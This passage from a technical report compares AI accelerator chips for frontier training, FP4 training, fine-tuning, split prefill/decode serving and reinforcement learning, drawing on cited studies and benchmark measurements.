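A fixed number of tokens per step also limits how many chips can share the work. A step of 6.3 million tokens gives each of 1,300 B200s about 4,900 tokens, but each of 19,600 H20s only 320. Since these tokens come in sequences of 8,192, the H20s would have to split individual sequences or split the model more finely, and both require more communication. Developers can enlarge the batch, but beyond some size the extra tokens improve each update very little.

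More chips also means more failures. If each chip interrupted the run once every five years on average, a cluster of 1,300 B200s would stop about five times a week, and one of 19,600 H20s about eleven times a day. After each stop, the run restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since then. Chips also differ in reliability. IFP describes the software for Huawei's chips as prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters, and notes that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on them.

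### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Smaller number formats should widen the gap between old and new chips, because the A100 can't calculate in FP8 and the H100 can't calculate in FP4. This had mostly not happened by December 2025. IFP wrote that most models were trained in 16-bit formats, that FP8 was in early adoption and that no flagship model was known to have used FP4. Industry experts told IFP it was an open question whether training could take advantage of Blackwell's FP4 speed.

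The main evidence at the time was *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), in which Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, stayed close to that of an FP8 version, with a small gap late in the run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) then extended the method to a model with 55 billion active weights and 20 trillion tokens, or about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, two thirds of the example run. At three points, Nvidia switched a copy of the model to BF16 and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. On average, the FP4 model's loss was less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies. A full BF16 run would have been a stricter comparison than these short continuations.

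In FP4 training, some calculations may still use more than 4 bits. Nemotron 3 Ultra kept the last 16 of its 108 layers, as well as its attention projections and some other parts, in higher precision. Larger models seem to need this. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on models with 8 and 30 billion weights. Training of the 8-billion model became unstable after 300 billion tokens when all its linear layers were in FP4. With the last 15% of layers in BF16, it reached a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of BF16 training. Weaker methods in the comparison often looked better early on, so short tests are a poor guide. Dory1.0-4B, a smaller model, trained on 4.5 trillion tokens in FP4 without exempting its first or last layers.

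The gains in speed are much smaller than the specifications suggest. A B200's FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak, but *Dory1.0-4B* reports a speedup of only about 20%. Hu measured larger gains with an 8-billion-weight model trained on up to 160 billion tokens:

| Method | Tokens per second per chip | Speed relative to BF16 | Final training loss relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1.00 | |
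| Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% higher |
| The same, with the last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% higher |
| Hu's own software, in the related MXFP4 format | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% higher |

A rough calculation explains the middle rows. When training runs at 44% of peak, matrix arithmetic takes at most 44% of the time if it runs at full speed. Making it four times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged speeds up training by only 1.5 times. Hu achieved a larger speedup by combining the conversion to 4 bits with neighbouring operations, which reduces memory reads and writes.

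In the example run, speedups of 1.2 to 2 would reduce the number of B200s from 1,300 to between 650 and 1,070, while the number of A100s would stay at 9,300. But the faster methods in Hu's tests also ended with a higher loss, which takes more training to make up for.

Some training that involves FP4 doesn't need FP4 circuits. After its main training, *DeepSeek-V4* has a further stage that adapts it to 4-bit expert weights. The software expands these weights to FP8 without loss before multiplying, so Hopper chips can do the work at their normal FP8 speed.

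### How long chips stay in frontier training

According to IFP's report, recent chip generations have stayed in use for frontier training for roughly four years on average. The data come from Epoch AI, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was published. A chip's lifespan runs from its release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median lifespan for five designs, starting with the V100, was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years.

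Five designs are a small sample, and the method slightly overstates chip lifespans because developers publish models weeks or months after training them. Epoch AI treats a chip as retired after seven months without a new frontier model trained on it, so a later one would lengthen the estimate. IFP expects lifespans to shorten because Nvidia now releases a generation about once a year instead of every two to three years.

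The H100 came out in 2022, so a four-year lifespan would end in 2026. In December 2025, IFP knew of no published model trained on Blackwell. The evidence since then points to a change of generation roughly on schedule:

- Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra used FP4 arithmetic, which Hopper chips don't have.
- gentic.news' *GPT-5.5 Is a Blackwell-Native Model, Says OpenAI Engineer* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on GB200 and GB300 systems, but the claim rests on a post on X.
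- Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* recovered traces of models' initial weights and searched for the hardware that reproduces them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, while earlier ones from the same companies matched Hopper. This identifies the chips that created the initial weights and makes it likely, but not certain, that Blackwell also did the training.

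Nvidia's chip generations don't account for all frontier AI work. Google trains on its own TPUs, and Anthropic has used Amazon's Trainium chips. DeepSeek may train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Chinese press report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

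Old chips stop being used for frontier training mainly because the training runs become too large for them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた* (ずんこ。, 2026). If those were B200s, matching the BF16 speed of 100,000 of them would take about 230,000 H100s, 720,000 A100s or 1.5 million H20s. IFP estimates that about 1.46 million H20s had been installed worldwide by the end of 2025.

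Developers can use old chips for longer with smaller models. When Epoch AI extended its analysis to all notable models, the longest chip lifespan rose to 6.5 years, but the median fell to 2.1 years because the wider set includes several less popular chips that developers soon stopped using.

### Fine-tuning, embeddings, images and video

Many other compute-bound jobs are small enough to run on one chip or one server. They take longer on an old chip, but they avoid the communication and failures of a large cluster. The table gives calculated times for four such jobs, again assuming 40% of BF16 peak speed.

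| Job | H20 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3-70B with added matrices on 100 million tokens, eight chips | 16 hours | 7.8 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Embedding a billion tokens with a 0.5-billion-weight model, one chip | 4.7 hours | 2.2 hours | 42 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Generating one image, one chip | 108 seconds | 51 seconds | 16 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Generating one short video, one chip | 94 minutes | 45 minutes | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |

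Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small amount of new text. Arithmetic limits its speed, but whether a chip can do it at all often depends on memory. Training Llama-3-70B at 18 bytes per weight takes more memory than a server with eight A100s has. A common solution, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The server then stores gradients and optimiser state only for the added matrices and skips the multiplication that computes gradients for the original weights. This reduces the arithmetic from six operations per weight per token to about four.

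Full fine-tuning of the largest models still takes a cluster, though not necessarily one with the newest chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team fine-tuned all of the model's weights on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to the Shenzhen government. At 18 bytes per weight, the model would take up about 29 of the cluster's 128 terabytes of memory. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, covers the same project and notes that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but are struggling with training.

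An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, which a search engine can use to find texts with similar meanings. It processes all the tokens of a text together and generates none, so the work resembles prefill without decode. Processing very short texts one at a time would be memory-bound, but an operator indexing a large collection can batch them. These models are usually small and each text is a separate job, so a large collection can be divided among many old chips that barely need to communicate.

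Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in repeated passes. Each pass processes all the patches of the image or video at once, so the accelerator reads the weights once for thousands of patches, even with a single user. The table's figures are for a transformer with 14 billion weights, 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, running 50 passes over 4,096 patches for the image and 75,000 for the video. Attention accounts for about a tenth of the arithmetic for the image and more than two thirds for the video. An A100 is adequate for images if users can wait a minute, and for videos if they can wait most of an hour.

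## Dividing one workload between different chips

Prefill is compute-bound and decode is usually memory-bound, so an operator with two kinds of chip can run prefill on the chips with faster arithmetic and decode on those with more memory bandwidth per dollar. Operators can similarly divide reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task.

### Separate servers for prefill and decode

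In a split service, prefill servers and decode servers each hold a copy of the model. A router sends each new prompt to a prefill server, which processes it and fills the KV cache. The cache then travels over the network to a decode server, which generates the answer. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls this arrangement the industry standard.

Running prefill and decode on separate chips helps even when the chips are identical, because prefill interrupts decode when they share a server. On eight H100s, an 8,192-token prompt for Llama-3-70B takes at least 156 milliseconds of arithmetic, while a decode step for 32 such requests takes at least 8.4 milliseconds. Each new prompt can delay the next token of every other request by about 19 decode steps. The operator has to leave some capacity unused to keep these delays acceptable.

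Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024) showed how much this matters in Splitwise, an early design for split serving. They compared three simulated clusters, with the first as the baseline:

| Cluster | Servers | Cost | Power | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100s running both phases | 70 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A100s, split | 45 prefill, 25 decode | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| H100s for prefill, A100s for decode | 25 prefill, 26 decode | 1.14 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

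Nearly all of the gain came from separating the phases. The mixed cluster did slightly less work per dollar than the split A100 cluster (2.3 times the baseline versus 2.4), because an H100 server cost more than twice as much per hour as an A100 server. The mixed cluster's main advantage was that it needed 27% fewer servers.

### Moving the KV cache

Splitting a workload between chips requires transferring the cache. Llama-3-70B stores 327,680 bytes per token, so an 8,192-token prompt produces a 2.68-gigabyte cache. The table gives calculated minimum transfer times for this model and two 2026 models with smaller caches. The calculations leave out the fixed-size state of Kimi K3's linear layers. Network speeds are in gigabits per second (Gb/s), and 8 Gb/s is one gigabyte per second.

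| Model | Cache for 8,192 tokens | 400 Gb/s | 80 Gb/s | 25 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2,684 MB | 54 ms | 268 ms | 859 ms |
| Kimi K3 | 226 MB | 4.5 ms | 23 ms | 72 ms |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25 MB | 0.5 ms | 2.5 ms | 8 ms |

Whether a transfer is worthwhile depends on what the decode server would otherwise have to do. Suppose an H100 server runs prefill for an H20 server. The H20 server would need at least 1.04 seconds to process the prompt itself, and the H100 server needs 0.16, a saving of 0.89 seconds. The slowest link that still shortens the user's wait is:

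break-even link speed = cache bytes / (prefill time on decode server − prefill time on prefill server)

For Llama-3-70B this comes to about 3 gigabytes per second, or 24 Gb/s. But a link that slow would leave the H100 server idle most of the time. At full speed, the server fills about 17 gigabytes of cache per second, so it needs a link of almost 140 Gb/s to pass on everything it produces. Real servers run below peak speed, so they need somewhat less. Very long prompts also reduce the requirement, to about 67 Gb/s at 128,000 tokens, because attention adds arithmetic without adding to the cache.

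With a link that fast, the transfer need not delay the answer. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), the serving system Mooncake sends each layer's cache while later layers are still running. A connector for vLLM, a widely used serving program, fetches the whole cache after prefill, so the answer can't start until the transfer finishes.

Splitting the work compares less favourably with using an H100 server for everything. With 32 requests of 8,192 tokens, the H20 server's extra bandwidth saves at most 1.4 milliseconds per decode step. It takes about 40 output tokens to recover the time spent on a transfer at 400 Gb/s, and about 630 at 25 Gb/s. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) found a similar pattern when it modelled A100s for prefill and GroqRack, a system built for fast decode, joined by 25 Gb/s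 Ethernet. The combination always beat GroqRack alone, because the A100s saved at least 2 milliseconds per prompt token and the transfer added at most 0.21. It lost to A100s alone when the time saved in decode was less than the transfer time.

Agents can make transfers much larger. Some services, including Mooncake and DeepSeek's, send the full cache to a newly chosen decode server at every turn. For the 16 agents in the earlier example, each of which calls Llama-3-70B 50 times, this would total 15 terabytes. One 400 Gb/s link would take five minutes to carry it, nearly as long as an H20 server needs for all the decode. If each agent's cache stayed on one decode server between turns, only the cache for new prompt tokens would need to be sent, which would take less than nine seconds.

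*Not All Prefills Are Equal* goes further by letting decode servers process the new text of later turns themselves. This works well for short tool results, but long ones would put compute-bound work back on the chips least suited to it. *SmartGen* (2026) also reduces the traffic, but by sending only the cache entries that attention selects.

### Mixed chips and chips for one phase

Recent experiments have paired GPUs with quite different accelerators. *HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used A100s for prefill and the p150a, a cheaper accelerator from Tenstorrent, for decode. In an initial test of Llama 3.1 70B with 512-token prompts and 128-token answers, four A100s were 2.52 times as fast as four p150as in prefill but only 1.16 times as fast in decode. The mixed system came within 8% of the performance of an all-GPU system under the same latency targets, at up to 2.03 times the performance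 per dollar. Much of that gain reflects the chips' prices. The reported figures imply about $28,000 for four A100s and $5,600 for four p150as.

The two chips also store the KV cache in different memory layouts and use different communication software. The simplest workaround is to copy the cache through the servers' ordinary memory and rearrange it there. Park and colleagues built a direct path that moved 2.56 gigabytes of data 25 times as fast. Without such software, slow transfers can cancel out the advantage of a mixed system.

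Operators can also specialise identical chips through software. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a service in which ordinary vLLM servers do the prefill and pass urgent requests to decode servers running TileRT, a program that keeps the whole model running as one continuous process on the GPU. Eight B200s running TileRT gave a single user 340 tokens per second. The best conventional result was 181, on newer GB300s. Xiaomi and Z.ai use TileRT in production. But each decode server handles only one request at a time, which lowers total output.

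Some chips are built for only one phase. In September 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a prefill chip that uses cheaper graphics memory instead of HBM. SemiAnalysis argues that buying specialised decode chips fixes an operator's ratio of prefill to decode capacity, whereas an operator with GPUs can move them between phases as demand changes. The argument applies equally to prefill chips.

That ratio can change a great deal with answer length. By the earlier bounds, an H100 server can process 6.4 prompts of 8,192 tokens per second, and an H20 server with 32 requests can generate about 4,500 tokens per second. Each H100 server can therefore supply 1.4 H20 servers if answers average 1,000 tokens, or 5.7 if they average 4,000. An operator who had bought chips for the shorter answers would have most of the prefill capacity idle if answers grew to 4,000 tokens. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory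 Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) attributes imbalances even among identical GPUs to the rigid division into prefill and decode groups.

### How reinforcement learning divides

Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining to improve a model at tasks such as mathematics, coding and tool use. The model generates many attempts at each task, a program or another model scores them, and an update adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The servers that generate attempts then receive the new weights, and the loop repeats.

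Generating the attempts is mostly decode, while the update is ordinary training on the finished attempts. The update takes six operations per weight per token and generation takes two, so the update accounts for about three quarters of the arithmetic. It usually takes a much smaller share of the time, however, because decode is memory-bound.

The table gives calculated rates for Llama-3-70B on eight chips. The generation rates are upper bounds for 32 requests of 8,192 tokens. The update rates assume that the eight chips run at 40% of BF16 peak speed and belong to a cluster large enough to hold the training data in memory.

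| Eight chips | Generation, tokens per second | Update, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,500 | 1,100 |
| H100 | 3,800 | 7,500 |

Eight H100s running updates could thus process the output of 16 other H100s or about 13 H20s. If an H100 costs 2.85 times as much as an H20, the mixed cluster would process nearly 1.9 times as many tokens per dollar as the all-H100 one. The gain should be smaller in practice because larger batches favour the H100 and the calculation leaves out prefill, scoring and the network.

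The measured share of training time spent on each stage varies with the task. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used 32 H800s to train an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software. Generation took 54% of the average step, the model update took 23%, and starting the sandboxes where the model ran its code took 15%. In steps where sandboxes failed, restarting them took far longer than generation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that generation and updates usually take similar amounts of time.

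### Experiments with H20s and H800s

Three groups have tested mixed clusters for reinforcement learning. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (*StreamRL*, 2025) ran generation for a 7-billion-weight model on 32 H20s in one data centre and updates on H800s in another, with an 80 Gb/s link between them. Yan and colleagues compared mixed and single-type clusters of equal cost. Gao and colleagues kept updates on 32 H800s and varied only the chips used for generation, at roughly equal cost.

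| Experiment | Chips for generation | Compared with | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | H20 | H800s for everything | 1.23 to 1.31 times the throughput per dollar |
| Yan and colleagues | H20 | H800s for everything | 1.31 to 1.50 times the throughput |
| Yan and colleagues | H20 | H20s for everything | 2.29 to 2.76 times the throughput |
| Gao and colleagues | 64 H800s and 24 H20s | 72 H800s | steps 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast |
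| Gao and colleagues | 64 H800s and 24 H20s | 208 H20s | steps 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast |

Yan and colleagues' results may favour the H20. They list their H800s at 756 TFLOP/s and 2 TB/s, which match the slower expansion-card version of the chip. The other two groups list 989.5 TFLOP/s and 3.35 TB/s.

H20s alone did worst in Gao and colleagues' comparison, even though they were only generating attempts. They did worst because some tasks involve a lot of prefill. One test compared six H20s with two H800s of about the same total cost. On mathematics problems with fewer than five turns and long reasoning, the H20s finished in 49 to 79% of the H800s' time. On FrozenLake, a game that takes 20 to 100 turns, the H800s needed as little as 53% of the H20s' time, because the model had to process a new observation at every turn. The mixed cluster therefore used H20s for mathematics and some games,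 and H800s for prefill-heavy tasks.

Splitting each request between the two chips gave a smaller speedup. Running prefill on H800s and decode on H20s made generation 1.03 to 1.05 times as fast for a dense model and 1.11 to 1.21 times as fast for a mixture-of-experts model. Generation was slower with three prefill servers and one decode server than with either of the other splits tested.

*Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to older and slower chips. Its generation cluster combined H800s with two cheaper accelerators, the BI-V150 and the A910X. The A910X has almost exactly the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and slightly less bandwidth. The last two columns of the table divide the reported specifications by the hourly cost.

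| Chip | Cost per hour | BF16, TFLOP/s | Bandwidth, TB/s | TFLOP/s per dollar-hour | TB/s per dollar-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI-V150 | $0.22 | 96 | 0.80 | 436 | 3.6 |
| A910X | $0.67 | 313 | 1.94 | 467 | 2.9 |
| H800 | $2.00 | 989 | 3.35 | 495 | 1.7 |

Arithmetic costs about the same on all three chips, but the cheaper ones offer about twice as much bandwidth per dollar. The H800 still generated text fastest at every context length tested. Li and colleagues therefore kept large batches of short attempts on the cheaper chips and moved long attempts to chips with high bandwidth. Compared with the best alternative scheduler, this raised decode throughput by up to 48% and cut the 95th-percentile completion time by up to 64%.

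The case for splitting is weaker when all the chips are the same. According to *What Broke & Why*, the measured saving from separating generation from updates is 25 to 50% of training time, less than the three- to fivefold speedup practitioners often cite. Running both phases at once can save at most the length of the shorter one. With Gao and colleagues' shares of 54% and 23%, that is 30% of the two phases' combined time.

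Even this assumes that each phase runs as fast as before, which takes extra chips. With a fixed number of chips, running both phases on every chip can give higher throughput. *CTRL* (2026) did this on eight H100s and got 1.10 times the throughput of dividing the chips evenly between the phases and 1.42 times that of dividing them six to two. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on H800s, where dividing the chips gave 1.06 to 1.41 times the throughput of a system in which the phases took turns on the same chips, though part of that gain came from better scheduling.

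### Links, stale models and long attempts

Generation servers need a copy of the new weights after each update, and they send back only text, which is small. They don't need to exchange gradients or communicate with each other, so they can sit in another data centre, but a slow link still slows training. Yan and colleagues had only 1.5 gigabytes per second between their H20 and H800 machines. Copying the weights took 13.5% of training time on average, compared with 1.9% on H800s alone. For the 14-billion-weight model, copying took 113 seconds, although one copy of the weights at 16 bits should cross the link in about 19, probably because several servers each needed a copy.

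Better software can hide most of this delay. In Gao and colleagues' system, sending a 32-billion-weight model between clusters took 157 seconds, but generation stopped for less than 10 of them. Zhong and colleagues report sending a 72-billion-weight model over their 80 Gb/s link in less than 10 seconds. At 16 bits per weight, this should take at least 14 seconds, so they may have sent the weights in a smaller format. The delay is a small part of a step that lasts many minutes. *What Broke & Why* puts the delay within one server below 0.2% of the step.

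Keeping both groups of chips busy is harder. Gao and colleagues describe a production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, with five generating for every one running updates. The update chips still spent up to 62% of a step waiting for enough finished attempts. Generation work also often grows during training, as models learn to write longer answers. Zhong and colleagues' system responds by adding generation servers. When they doubled the maximum answer length during a test, the system twice added eight GPUs.

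To avoid waiting, most split systems continue generating with slightly old weights while the update runs. The model then trains on attempts by an earlier version of itself, and training can become unstable if that version is too old. *OrchestrRL* (2026) describes a lag of one update as the most common setting. In Zhong and colleagues' test with a 32-billion-weight model, a lag of one gave almost the same learning curve as no lag. Gao and colleagues found that a lag of two sped up early training but slightly delayed reaching the target score. Lags of up to six made steps at most 1.22 times as fast as a lag of one, so allowing older attempts does little to make up for slow chips.

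Long attempts make both problems worse. In the production run, the longest attempt in each step was at least five times the average length, and attempts could reach 46,000 tokens. An A100 server with full memory generates at most 25 tokens per second for each Llama-3-70B request, so a 46,000-token attempt would take at least half an hour. As other attempts finish, the batch shrinks and the server's output falls. The system can discard a long attempt once it is too old, but that wastes the work and removes the hardest problems from the training data.

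A better solution is to give long attempts more bandwidth from the start. Zhong and colleagues trained a small model to predict which prompts would lead to long answers. It identified 87% of the longest fifth, and sending those to servers with smaller batches raised total throughput by 8%. Li and colleagues move attempts between servers while they are running. Within a cluster of compatible chips, the new server can load the existing KV cache. Between incompatible chips, it has to rerun prefill on the whole attempt, which is slow on the chips that would benefit most from the move.

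### How much of training can move to other chips

As reinforcement learning takes up more of a developer's training, a smaller share of that training needs chips with fast arithmetic. At the production run's ratio, a developer with 3,000 GPUs would use 500 for updates and 2,500 for generation. If half of all training chip-hours went to reinforcement learning at that ratio, generation would use about 40% of the total. It would use a third if generation took two thirds of the reinforcement learning chips, as in the Llama-3-70B calculation, rather than five sixths. Much of the generation could run on H20s or A100-class chips, in several data centres if necessary.

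The updates and the pretraining before them would still need fast arithmetic. Yan and colleagues found that even five H20s could not match one H800 in training. The share of generation that suits chips with high bandwidth also depends on what developers train models to do. The H20 is better for long reasoning with few turns, while the H800 is better for agents that read a lot of new text at every turn.

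## Checking the calculation against measured performance

Real systems run slower than their roofline bounds. The percentage shortfall varies with the chip, the software and the network between chips, so some chips rank differently by measured performance than by their bounds.

### One request at a time

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, from May 2026, timed decode at a batch size of one on four Nvidia chips, including two smaller data-centre cards with slower memory, the L4 and the L40S. It tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in BF16, with contexts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Dividing the calculated minimum time by the measured time gives the share of peak bandwidth that each chip used.

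| Chip | Peak bandwidth, GB/s | Median share used | Range | Llama-3.1-8B at 2,048 tokens, calculated minimum | The same, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 | 69% | 35–81% | 54.4 ms | 69.9 ms |
| L40S | 864 | 54% | 34–72% | 18.9 ms | 26.5 ms |
| A100 | 2,039 | 27% | 19–42% | 8.0 ms | 19.3 ms |
| H100 | 3,350 | 26% | 19–31% | 4.9 ms | 16.1 ms |

The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but was only 4.3 times as fast in the last column.

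Part of the reason is that starting programs on the GPU takes about the same time on any GPU, so it lengthens each step by a larger percentage on those with faster memory. A decode step for Qwen-2.5-7B consists of about 280 kernels, small programs that the server's CPU starts one after another on the GPU. If starting them adds 3 milliseconds to each step, the step becomes 6% longer on the L4, where reading the weights and cache takes at least 51 milliseconds, and 65% longer on the H100, where it takes 4.6 milliseconds.

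The study measured the overhead with CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the sequence of kernels once and then starts them all with a single command, without changing the kernels themselves. For Qwen at 2,048 tokens, this cut the H100's average step from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds over ten sessions, a speedup of 1.26. On the L4, the speedup was only 1.03. The study's preset threshold was 1.15, and a smaller speedup on the H100 or a larger one on the L4 would have counted against the explanation. At a batch size of four, the H100's speedup fell to 1.11 because the kernels had more work while the overhead stayed about the same.

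CUDA Graphs removed 3 of the roughly 10 milliseconds by which the H100 exceeded its calculated minimum time, and the chip still used only 39% of its bandwidth. These measurements support launch overhead as one cause of the gap, which is a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that it is the binding constraint on the H100.

At the longest context tested, every chip used a smaller share of its bandwidth, which launch overhead also can't explain. Because that overhead is fixed, the share should rise as the cache grows. For Llama-3.1-8B on the H100, going from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens should add about half a millisecond of cache reading, but it added 10 milliseconds. The most likely cause is attention software that copies and expands the cache at every step, whereas the decode formula assumes a single read. The study ran the models in general-purpose PyTorch software rather than a serving program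 such as vLLM, so its percentages probably exaggerate the shortfall in production.

Even heavily tuned software falls well short of the calculated limit at a batch size of one. SemiAnalysis calculates that eight B200s have enough bandwidth to give a single user 3,047 tokens per second with the model GLM-5 in FP4. FP8 doubles the bytes, which lowers the limit to about 1,500. TileRT, which keeps the whole model running as one process, reached 494 in FP8 with short prompts, about a third of that limit. CUDA Graphs can't close this gap because the kernels remain separate, and each one discards its on-chip data when it ends. Memory latency, the delay before requested data starts to arrive, has not improved, although bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation.

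On the L4, memory traffic was the main limit at short contexts, but the benefit of smaller weights depended on the software. Storing Qwen's weights in about 4 bits lowers the calculated minimum time per step from 51 to 13 milliseconds. The measured time fell from 62 milliseconds to 59 with bitsandbytes, 45 with AutoAWQ, and 17 with ExLlamaV2, which has kernels tuned for the L4's generation. Assuming the full benefit of 4-bit weights would therefore give a nearly correct estimate for ExLlamaV2, but the other two programs took more than three times as long as that estimate.

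### When a chip is too large for the work

An H100 also needs more parallel work than a small chip. It has 132 streaming multiprocessors (processing units), and a kernel divides a matrix multiplication into blocks that it distributes among them. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* found that the multiplication that computes queries, keys and values in Llama-3-8B produces only 96 blocks during decode, which leaves 36 units idle. Having slightly more blocks than units can waste even more capacity. With 133 blocks of equal size, 132 would run in one round and the last would need a second, so the kernel would take twice as long as with 132 blocks for under 1% more work.

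This effect can make a smaller chip faster than a larger one. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* timed Llama-3.2-3B with 32 requests on an H100 and an L40S. The H100 has more than twice the bandwidth, so the roofline formula predicts that it will be faster, but the L40S ran most of the layers faster. The H100 was faster on the final multiplication, which scores 128,256 possible tokens and therefore has enough blocks to fill it. These tests used 32-bit arithmetic to make the model's answers reproducible, so the ranking could differ in ordinary 16-bit serving.

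A high utilisation reading doesn't rule out such problems. In the Hopper study's run of Qwen3-14B with 32 requests, Nvidia's profiler showed matrix multiplications keeping the H100 about 72% busy. But the H100's matrix circuits process 64 rows at a time in BF16, so 32 requests fill only half the rows and the rest is padding. A single request fills less than 2%. Work in the 32-request run still stalled mainly while waiting for memory. Padding adds no time while memory is the limit, but it makes the chip look much closer to its arithmetic limit than it is.

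### Measured ratios between the A100, H100, H200 and H20

Two chips can both run far below their bounds and still differ in speed by about the ratio of those bounds. The table gives the same May 2026 study's measured step times for Llama-3.1-8B at a batch size of one. The H100's memory bandwidth is 1.64 times the A100's.

| Context, tokens | A100 | H100 | H100's speed relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
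| 2,048 | 19.3 ms | 16.1 ms | 1.20 |
| 4,096 | 22.5 ms | 16.0 ms | 1.41 |
| 8,192 | 29.0 ms | 18.3 ms | 1.58 |
| 16,384 | 41.5 ms | 26.1 ms | 1.59 |

Fixed overhead hides most of the H100's advantage at short contexts. The ratio is close to 1.64 at long contexts, even though each chip uses only about a fifth of its peak bandwidth. The extra time at long contexts is evidently spent on memory traffic, which the H100 handles faster in proportion to its bandwidth.

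Memory capacity can matter far more than compute speed or memory bandwidth. By the roofline formula, the H200's faster memory should make it at most 1.43 times as fast as the H100. SemiAnalysis measured larger differences in InferenceX, its public benchmark of the same models on many systems. It ran DeepSeek-R1 in FP8 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The H200's throughput per chip was 2.4 times the H100's when each user received 45 tokens per second, and 4.9 times at 97 tokens per second. DeepSeek-R1's 671 gigabytes of weights are too large for eight H100s, but they fit on eight H200s and leave over 400 gigabytes for caches.

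The difference nearly disappears with a model that fits easily on either chip. On gpt-oss 120B, whose weights take up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each, SemiAnalysis found that the H200 was 7% ahead at 90 tokens per second per user and 11% ahead at 143.

The best-known estimate for the H20 is also the oldest. In 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated that it was over 20% faster than the H100. Later measurements are lower. Yan and colleagues' costs implied that the H20 was slightly slower than the H800, the H100's Chinese-market equivalent. In Gao and colleagues' test on mathematics problems, six H20s beat two H800s, but each H20 ran at only 42 to 68% of an H800's speed. That probably understates the H20 somewhat, because spreading the same attempts over three times as many chips gives each chip smaller, less efficient batches. Both results come from reinforcement learning, where batch size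 and context change constantly as attempts grow and finish. They don't refute the calculated lead for small batches, but they show that an H20 can easily lose that lead in real work.

### Seventy-two chips with fast links

The largest measured gaps are between H100s and Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, each of which connects 72 Blackwell chips with fast links. The next table shows InferenceX results for DeepSeek-R1 in FP8, with the same prompt and answer lengths as before. The B200 figures are from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100*, and the GB300 figures are from a similar SemiAnalysis comparison. Each column is for a fixed number of tokens per second per user.

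| System | Tokens/s per chip at 45 | At 71 | At 97 | Thousand tokens/s per megawatt at 45 | At 71 | At 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 740 | 281 | 154 | 540 | 205 | 113 |
| H200 | 1,773 | 974 | 758 | 1,294 | 711 | 553 |
| B200 | 5,215 | 2,846 | 1,429 | 3,050 | 1,665 | 836 |
| GB300 rack | 8,703 | 7,167 | 5,528 | 4,105 | 3,381 | 2,607 |

The GB300 has 12 times the H100's throughput per chip at 45 tokens per second per user, 26 times at 71 and 36 times at 97. The ratios per megawatt are lower, at 8, 17 and 23, because a GB300 uses more power than an H100. These per-megawatt figures are less certain because, for systems that split prefill from decode, SemiAnalysis calculates power per prefill chip or per decode chip rather than across all the chips. SemiAnalysis found a similar pattern for the GB200, which has 11, 26 and 32 times the H100's throughput per chip at 54, 77 and 100 tokens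 per second.

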